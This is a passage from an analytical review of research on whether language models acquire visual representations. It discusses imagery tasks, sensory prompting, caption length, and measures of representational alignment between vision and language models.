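Ratings and lists test what a model can report about experience. A stricter test is whether it can work out something that follows from how a scene looks. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) does this with an adapted version of a classic psychology task. In one item, the subject imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales wrote 48 new items, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers, and added 12 from the original 1989 study. A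 hundred people heard the instructions and answered without drawing. The two researchers and other people then rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted the intended picture.

| Subject | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales report that the o3 family, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro beat people. For o3 itself the evidence is weaker than they suggest, because its p-value of 0.0067 misses the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to allow for many comparisons. The lead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is well beyond chance. These models work on the task in words, and letting o3 generate pictures along the way lowered its score to 2.77. That is striking, since psychologists had long taken the task to require a picture in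 the mind. (The one participant who reported no mental imagery at all had the fifth-highest score among the hundred people.)

These results only partly agree with the sensory-prompting experiments. GPT-5's score rose steadily with the amount of reasoning it did before answering, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that writing brings out the visual information. But Qwen3, the model family in their main experiments, came last, even though every item included an instruction to imagine something. Apparently, a model's representations can become more like a vision encoder's when it describes a scene, even if the model still can't rotate a letter. The models that did best may also owe some of their skill to images in their training data, so their scores can't show what a model can learn from text alone.

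Singh, He and Linzen (2026) dealt with that problem in *A Failure of Imagination* by comparing language models with versions of the same models that had been further trained to handle images. They compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral. Each model had to read a short program that draws lines between given coordinates and count the rectangles and trapeziums the program would draw. They shuffled the lines of code, so the four sides of a shape could be far apart in the text. An answer counted as correct only if both numbers were right.

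Given only the code, the vision-trained models did about as badly as their text-only counterparts, but they did far better when they saw the finished drawing. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't help, except that reasoning helped the largest Qwen model count the shapes without telling the two kinds apart, probably because it could trace closed loops from the coordinates. The step-by-step prompt included a visual cue, "consider how the shapes would look on the canvas", which shows that asking for visualisation isn't always enough to get its benefits. This wasn't a direct test of sensory prompting, though, because the cue was one line among seven and Singh and colleagues didn't test the prompt without it.

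Singh and colleagues also trained simple linear maps to match a model's activations for a piece of code with DINOv2's vector for the corresponding drawing. The maps picked out the right drawing far more often than chance, and more often than maps trained on a network with random weights. The vision-trained models did no better than the text-only ones. These results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that text-only models share some structure with an image model. But the models still did poorly on the task that this structure should have helped with, so similarity to DINOv2 is weak evidence that a model can reason about how things look.

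The structure can become useful with further training. Singh and colleagues trained a copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to produce, from a drawing's code alone, the activations that the original model produces from the drawing itself. They never mentioned counting during this training and used at most four shapes per drawing. Afterwards the copy usually counted better from code than either the original or the text-only model, including on drawings with up to eight shapes. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the experiment covers only one artificial task. Still, it shows that activations modelled on those from images can improve answers to a text-only question. The copy learned these activations from thousands of matched drawings and programs, whereas a sensory prompt relies on what the model has already learned.

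## What the similarity score shows about a shared representation

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that models' representations converge as the models improve. The main sensory-prompting experiment doesn't test this prediction, because it changes only the prompt and keeps the model the same. The SEE cue's success therefore doesn't show that better models converge, and if the cue had done nothing, that would not have been a reason to give up the hypothesis.

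Wang and colleagues present their result as an extension of the earlier findings, which they call passive convergence. They argue that a user can also steer alignment while the model is running. This slightly complicates the hypothesis because, if the score depends on the prompt, each model has a range of scores, and someone has to decide which of them should rise as models improve.

One of their results does bear on the prediction, since larger Qwen3 models aligned better with the image and sound encoders under the matching cue. But in the 2024 experiment every language model read the same captions, and here each model's score came from text it had written itself. A larger model may score higher because it knows more about beetles and power stations and so writes better descriptions, even if it doesn't organise a given text in a more image-like way. Having the smaller models read the largest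 model's text would separate these two explanations. If all sizes then scored about the same, better writing would explain the rise.

### A fuller caption

The simplest rival explanation of the prompting effect is that a sensory cue makes the model write a fuller visual caption, and fuller captions align better. There is good evidence that fuller captions align better. Huh and colleagues had Llama 3 shorten the detailed descriptions in DCI to several lengths, compared each version with the photographs, and found that alignment was higher when a caption kept more detail.

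Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated the test on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long descriptions written by people. They used Qwen3-8B to shorten the descriptions to between 75% and about 10% of their original length. In the paper's example, a description of a teddy bear is cut from about 180 words to 35, which still mention the hat and the bow but not the tan paws or the grey wall. Alignment fell as the descriptions got shorter.

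Length alone can't explain the prompting result, because every condition in the main comparison had 128 tokens. The rival explanation must therefore be that the SEE text contains more *visual* information. That would explain most of what Wang and colleagues found, including the opposite effects of SEE and HEAR and the reversal when the model rewrote a visual description for hearing.

People who had looked at the photographs wrote the DOCCI descriptions used in the caption-length tests, whereas Qwen3 had only the caption and what it had learned from text. So even if the rival explanation is right, a model trained only on text has learned enough about appearances to write descriptions that bring its representations closer to an image model's. This is a real finding about what models can learn from text, though a less surprising one than the title *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* suggests.

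### The missing control

Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so its activations are the same, apart from small numerical differences, whether the model generated the tokens or somebody supplied them. Generation therefore affects the representation only by determining which words are in the continuation. One could get the same generative representation by running the model once on the prompt, caption and finished continuation together, then averaging the activations over the continuation.

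That leaves open whether the cue, which is still present earlier in the text, also changes how the model processes those words. One could test this by having the model read the text once without the instruction, as suggested for the rewritten descriptions. A better test would be to swap the prompts, putting the SEE text after the no-cue prompt and the no-cue text after the SEE prompt. One would also have to remove the opening sentences that restate the request.

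If the SEE text kept its full advantage, the words alone would explain it, and a person could write them too. If the advantage disappeared, the cue would be changing how the model encodes words, much stronger evidence for something like a visual mode of processing. A partial loss would show how much the words and the cue each contribute. Wang and colleagues didn't report this control, but their code is public and the test needs no new text.

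The likely reply is that the cues had the same effect across the layers, not only at the last one. But the fuller-caption explanation also predicts an effect throughout the network, because if the text is about shrimp and omelettes, every layer processes words about them.

The existing evidence suggests that the cue raises alignment by changing the text the model generates, since it didn't raise alignment when the model only read the caption, and editing the continuation was enough to change the score. Wang and colleagues might accept this conclusion, since they treat editing the text as editing the representation itself. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a representation. Prompting changes the representation if the term includes whatever the model goes on to write, but it may have changed only the input if the term means how the model encodes a given input.

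Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a model of alignment that makes the fuller-caption explanation more concrete. They propose that a model represents an input x roughly as a weighted sum of vectors for its attributes:

$$f(x)\approx\sum_{a\in S(x)}m_a(x)\,d_a$$

Here S(x) is the set of attributes that x has, d_a is the model's vector for attribute a, and m_a(x) is the weight the model gives that attribute. If the attribute vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, the similarity of two inputs depends mostly on the attributes they share:

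$$f(x)\cdot f(x')\approx\sum_{a\in S(x)\cap S(x')}m_a(x)\,m_a(x')$$

An input can then have the same neighbours in two models even if the models' attribute vectors point in quite different directions. As evidence, Bangachev and colleagues found that the sparse features they extracted, which are meant to correspond to such attributes, often aligned better between image and text models than the original vectors did.

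They didn't study sensory prompts, but their work is easy to apply here. The caption about fried rice has attributes such as "Thailand", "Malaysia" and "food". Text about shrimp and omelettes adds food attributes and gives them more weight, so other dishes become the nearest neighbours even if the model's vector for "food" stays the same.

### How fine the agreement is

Whatever causes the gain, it may reflect only broad similarity. The score compares each item's ten nearest neighbours out of about 1,000 items, or the nearest 1%, which is a fairly loose standard. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only one other car near it, and both models will match it with that one. In a large collection, the vision model may match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make.

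Koepke and colleagues tested this by using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searching for their neighbours in increasingly large collections. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours counted | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

With ten neighbours, the two models went from sharing 1.35 neighbours per item to about one per twelve items. That is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the agreement is real. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but arrange the items within them differently.

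Their control makes this convincing up to a point. As the collection grew, the single-neighbour score between two vision models or two language models fell by at most half, while the score between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold. But another experiment suggests that part of the fall comes from the measure. When they matched each caption with twelve generated pictures instead of one, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, although measures based on all pairwise similarities barely changed. A collection of 15 million items also contains many pictures that suit a caption about equally well, so two models can pick different ones even if their representations differ little.

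Wang and colleagues measured the effect of sensory prompting using ten nearest neighbours among about 1,000 items, so the gains they found are in coarse agreement. The fried rice example is consistent with this, since its neighbours changed category, from things linked to Asia to other dishes. We can't tell from the score whether the cue helps the model distinguish rice wrapped in an omelette from rice on a plate.

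Richer text doesn't seem to be enough for that. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash caption photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, at lengths from under 15 words to over 1,000. They then ranked the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlated the rankings between models. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but levelled off by 100 to 250 words, at 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Within a single ImageNet class, the figure was 77–85%, so the models share some of the finer structure.

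The same thing happened on the 1,024 Wikipedia items used for sensory prompting. With Gemini's captions, the rank correlation between vision and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64, levelling off at a caption length of around 250 words. The correlation between language models was 0.92 or more. Koepke and colleagues also gave a million Wikipedia pictures new captions averaging 478 words. These captions produced higher neighbour scores than the originals, but the scores still fell as the collection grew.

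This limits what we should expect from a sensory prompt. A continuation of 128 to 256 tokens is roughly 100 to 200 words, about the length at which even accurate captions stop adding much. Gemini could also see the pictures, while a text-only model has to guess what they show. Those guesses are unlikely to produce fine-grained agreement that long, accurate descriptions did not.

A direct test would still be useful. Running all three prompts on a million captions would mean generating nearly 400 million tokens. A smaller test would use 1,000 photographs from a single category, such as food. Sorting captions into broad categories couldn't raise the score within one category, so any gain from the SEE cue would have to come from finer distinctions.

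### Corrections for model size

Gröger and colleagues found two reasons why larger models can score as more similar without being more similar. One is width, the number of entries in a model's vectors. With centered kernel alignment, the expected score for two unrelated models rises with the ratio of width to the number of items compared. With about 1,000 items and several thousand entries per vector, this can inflate the score greatly.

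The other is depth, because researchers often keep only the best score from all pairs of layers, as Huh did in 2024. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 40-layer model gives 960 scores to choose from. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum score for unrelated models can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

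$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the whole arrangement.

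Sensory prompting largely avoids these problems. The main experiment compares one model with itself, so width and depth are the same under every prompt. Wang and colleagues also average the layers instead of searching for the best one, and they use the neighbour score, whose chance level doesn't depend on width. The averaging and the choice of score protect the comparison between Qwen3 sizes as well. But the correction only removes similarity that would arise by chance, so coarse agreement remains coarse. Koepke and colleagues point out that the "local" neighbourhoods in Gröger and colleagues' test were also the nearest 1%.

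### Whether better models still align better

The hypothesis depends on alignment rising with ability, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 language models from the 2024 study and used it to predict the alignment of 36 newer ones on the original Wikipedia items. When they measured ability with tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, the line did worse than assuming every new model had the average alignment score. With two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the line explained 30% and 49% of the variation, but these predictions also failed when they looked at base models and further-trained models separately.

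The newer models included Qwen3 with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, nearly the same range that Wang and colleagues tested. Alignment levelled off among recent models reading fixed captions, while Qwen3 kept improving with size when it wrote its own text under a cue. Better writing may therefore account for some of the improvement, but the evidence is weak because a plateau across many model families doesn't mean that alignment is flat within Qwen3.

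Herbst and colleagues found the same trend with better captions. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 and correlated alignment with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| DOCCI, full length | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to about 10% | 0.59 |
| WiT | 0.46 |
| CC3M (short synthetic captions) | 0.26 |

The trend held even after the DOCCI captions were severely shortened, so length isn't what matters most. Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions have to be clean and visually informative. That is plausible, since WiT has captions like "Hamburg branch", but 21 models are too few to establish that the WiT and DOCCI correlations differ. The 95% confidence interval for the WiT correlation runs from about 0.04 to 0.74, which includes the DOCCI figure.

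The two groups also asked different questions. Koepke and colleagues tested whether the earlier trend line predicts newer models, while Herbst and colleagues looked for a correlation across older and newer models together. If alignment rises and then flattens, the line will predict newer models poorly, but the correlation will still be positive. Even on DOCCI, arithmetic ability did not correlate significantly with alignment, so the trend, where it exists, seems to involve knowledge of the world more than reasoning.

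Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 is high or low, and Herbst and colleagues help answer that question. Two models of the same type typically reached only about 0.5, so 0.5 is a more realistic standard than 1. By that standard, the best WiT score between DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, 0.143, is low. On DOCCI and on COCO, which has concise captions written by people, vision models and text-embedding models scored just above 0.3. That is slightly higher than the score between CLIP's own image and text encoders, even though CLIP learned from matched pictures and captions. A newer model trained on both pictures and text, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, reached 0.41 on COCO and 0.45 on DOCCI, so there is room for separately trained models to become more alike.

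### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that convergence is only local. The paper argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while centered kernel alignment is global and depends on them.

You and colleagues therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. Agreement exceeded chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models and generally rose with model size. Pairs with higher neighbour scores also tended to have more similar trees, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

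They then gave less credit to a shared link when the two models disagreed about its length. If the rescaled distances are D and D′, the credit is

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D-\log D'|}{\tau}\right)$$

This τ sets how strict the comparison is and is unrelated to the threshold in Gröger and colleagues' correction. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in distance reduces the credit to 0.39. The neighbour score kept 39% of its original value at that setting, and the tree score kept 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6%. The formula can only reduce credit, so some fall was inevitable. More tellingly, the advantage of larger models also shrank as the comparison became stricter.

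Models agree on more than small neighbourhoods, but they agree mainly on which items belong together and much less on how far apart those items are. The study by You and colleagues used the same 1,024 Wikipedia items, however, so it doesn't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

A sensory cue could therefore give a caption the right neighbours but the wrong distances. The follow-up by Wang, Isola and Cheung offers some evidence against this, because centered kernel alignment, which does depend on distances, was also higher for generated text than for the prompt. But that comparison was between writing text and reading the prompt, with the SEE cue present in both. Applying You and colleagues' stricter score to continuations generated with the SEE cue and with no cue would test the cue itself, and the result would be especially useful if it came from another group.
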